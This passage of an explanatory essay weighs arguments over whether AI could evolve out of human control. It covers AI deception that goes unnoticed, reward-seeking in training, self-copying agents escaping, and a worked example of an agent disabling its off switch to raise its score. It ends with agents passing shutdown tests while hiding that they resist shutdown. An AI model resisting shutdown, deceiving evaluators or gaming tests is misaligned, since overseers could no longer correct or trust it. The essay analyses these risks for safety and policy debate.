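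**Later selection can undo earlier selection.** A developer may select AI for obedience, but a social media platform may then select it for attracting attention, and a criminal for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that people would still be doing the selecting, as they were when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive. His reply bears more on who would be to blame than on how dangerous the AI would be.

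The paper argues that present research is moving towards an ecosystem, and gives the Darwin Gödel Machine as the most advanced example. Boudry correctly points out that people chose the programming tasks that mostly determine which of the machine's agents reproduce. This makes the system a breeder setting, even though the agents rewrite their own code.

Boudry disputes the claim that intelligence makes AI harder to control, using chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have selected these programs for playing strength for decades, and they now easily beat the best human players without being any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes software and runs commands may be able to change the systems meant to control it.

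**AI already deceives people.** Boudry thinks this is mostly imitation. A language model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write like one, just as it will declare its love in a romance. Developers also retrain models that deceive people, so deception lowers a model's fitness. But this only works for deception they notice, just as the inspectors in the imaginary company caught only the rule-breakers that did not hide.

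### The reply of July 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) published a one-page answer, *Reply to Boudry*, on 2 July. Boudry then responded in another essay, *What Does AI Want?*

| Subject | Müller and colleagues | Boudry |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | If society might collapse, governments should act before the evidence is complete | Too much caution also does harm, as when countries suspended a life-saving COVID vaccine |
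| Testing | People can test only how a complex AI behaves, and may miss rare disasters | Dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance, without understanding genes |
| Deception | It gives AI power over people, which could help it gain the ability to copy itself | Language models only appear to deceive, because they have nothing to gain |
| Comparison with COVID | The routes by which such diseases reach people were known, and stricter rules could have limited them | Nobody could have known every route, and rules would only have lowered the risk |

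The last dispute is over the April paper's question of whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry had objected that the COVID virus's lineage had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI from the start. Müller and colleagues agree about the virus's history but say they meant the comparison as a warning to regulate in time.

They have the stronger argument about testing. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no disaster, the AI might still cause one in about 3 of every 10,000 tasks, because a failure that common has a 5% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests. At that rate, it would cause about 300,000 disasters in a billion customer tasks. This calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way in use as in tests. Dog breeders faced the same uncertainty, but a badly bred dog can harm only the people near it.

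Boudry argues that a moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more offspring, whereas a language model in use gains nothing by misleading anyone. But during training, if the grader gives a misleading answer a high score, reinforcement learning makes similar answers more likely, as we would expect from the reward-seeking studies. This can happen even if the model has no interest in its own future.

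The disagreement about precaution is smaller than it looks. Boudry accepts that a special rule may be justified when a technology could cause an irreversible catastrophe, so the remaining dispute is over how likely the catastrophe is. Müller and colleagues offer little evidence on this. They appeal to an intuition shared by their own team and Hendrycks, all of whom had already argued for similar conclusions. They also note that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission, which could make an ecosystem possible, though it isn't evolution.

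Both sides accept that letting AI evolve unsupervised would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents and thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape, by accident or because somebody releases them. The two sides disagree about how soon that could happen and whether AI is safe as long as people do the breeding.

They also differ over how bad an escape would be. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to hunt down the feral kind. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, or predators their prey. Boudry recognises one major exception, that people drove several large animals to extinction because they were so much cleverer, but argues that feral AI would lack that advantage because it would face domesticated AI. This is reassuring only if domesticated AI is obedient and about as capable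 as feral AI, and Müller and colleagues doubt that it would be obedient.

### Thresholds for evolvable AI

A regulator would need some way to tell when a product is becoming an evolving population. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings is useful but too vague to enforce. They propose checking AI systems for five properties. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how the check might work:

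| Property | In the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Creates copies or new agents by itself | Partly: agents write their offspring, but an outer program chooses the parents |
| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Yes, offspring start with a copy of their parent's code |
| Produces variation | Yes, agents add new features to the code |
| Faces selection | Yes, through scores on programming tasks |
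| Can act on its surroundings | Yes, agents can run commands and edit files |

The Darwin Gödel Machine has four of the properties and part of the fifth, but people still control what counts as success. Counting properties would therefore not distinguish a breeder setting from an ecosystem, because the difference depends on who chooses the parents, which is only one of the properties.

Rana and Singh's proposed rules for a release address this more directly. Agents could not obtain cloud computing or install themselves on new machines without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would record each system's ancestry, including the prompts, memories, tools and modified weights it had inherited. They would also test in unfamiliar conditions whether each system still allowed people to shut it down.

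Records of ancestry would be especially useful, because an investigator who found a harmful trait in one agent could trace its relatives. But most of these rules are prohibitions, and Rana and Singh do not say how much variation, or how many generations, would turn a product into an evolving population. Their rules would also do little to stop someone who ignored them and released an agent on purpose.

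### A reason to survive that does not depend on evolution

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a different reason to expect AI to protect itself. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist, so a capable agent has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been shut down. A capable agent also has a reason to gather money, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

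For example, suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that its operator will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.80. If it disables the switch first, the only remaining risk is a 5% chance that the delay will keep it from finishing, so its expected score is 0.95. An agent that chooses the higher expected score will disable the switch. The designer could prevent this by subtracting more than 0.15 for touching the switch, but would have to think of it in advance and do the same for every other way of avoiding shutdown.

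No step in this argument involves a population, inheritance or competition. It could apply to the only AI in the world. An evolved drive to survive and Omohundro's reason would look the same while an agent was working, but they differ in other ways:

| | Evolved drive to survive | Survival as a means to a goal |
|---|---|---|
| What produces it | Many generations in which survivors left more copies | A goal, the ability to plan, and an understanding of shutdown |
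| Would the agent resist shutdown once its task was finished? | Yes | No, unless it had further goals |
| Would it let a better agent with the same goal replace it? | Probably not | Yes |
| Does human control of copying remove the cause? | Yes, if breeders don't select for it | No |

The domestication argument therefore addresses only the idea of an evolved drive. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this by leaving instrumental convergence outside the paper's scope. A company could control every copy of an agent, select it purely for finishing long tasks, and still end up with one that avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing.

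In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that Omohundro's argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Drexler points out that the argument applies only to systems that act on goals, not to those that only reason about them. For example, a language model that explains how a thief might escape is not trying to escape. Boudry adds that an animal's goals are lasting drives tied to a sense of self, whereas a program's "goals" are narrow targets that matter only while it is doing a particular job.

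These objections limit the argument but don't refute it. Fetching coffee is a narrow goal too, and an agent that understood its off switch would have a reason to avoid being switched off until the coffee arrived. It would have little reason to take over the world, because extra power is of little use for a short job. Dominance is more useful for longer and more open-ended goals, so an agent told to keep a company profitable for decades would have more reason to seek it than one told to correct a spreadsheet.

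Breeders could also select against resistance to shutdown by testing agents for it and discarding any that show it. This should work on agents that don't recognise the tests. An agent that does recognise them, and has a goal beyond them, would have a reason to pass, because being discarded would stop it from achieving that goal, just as being switched off would.
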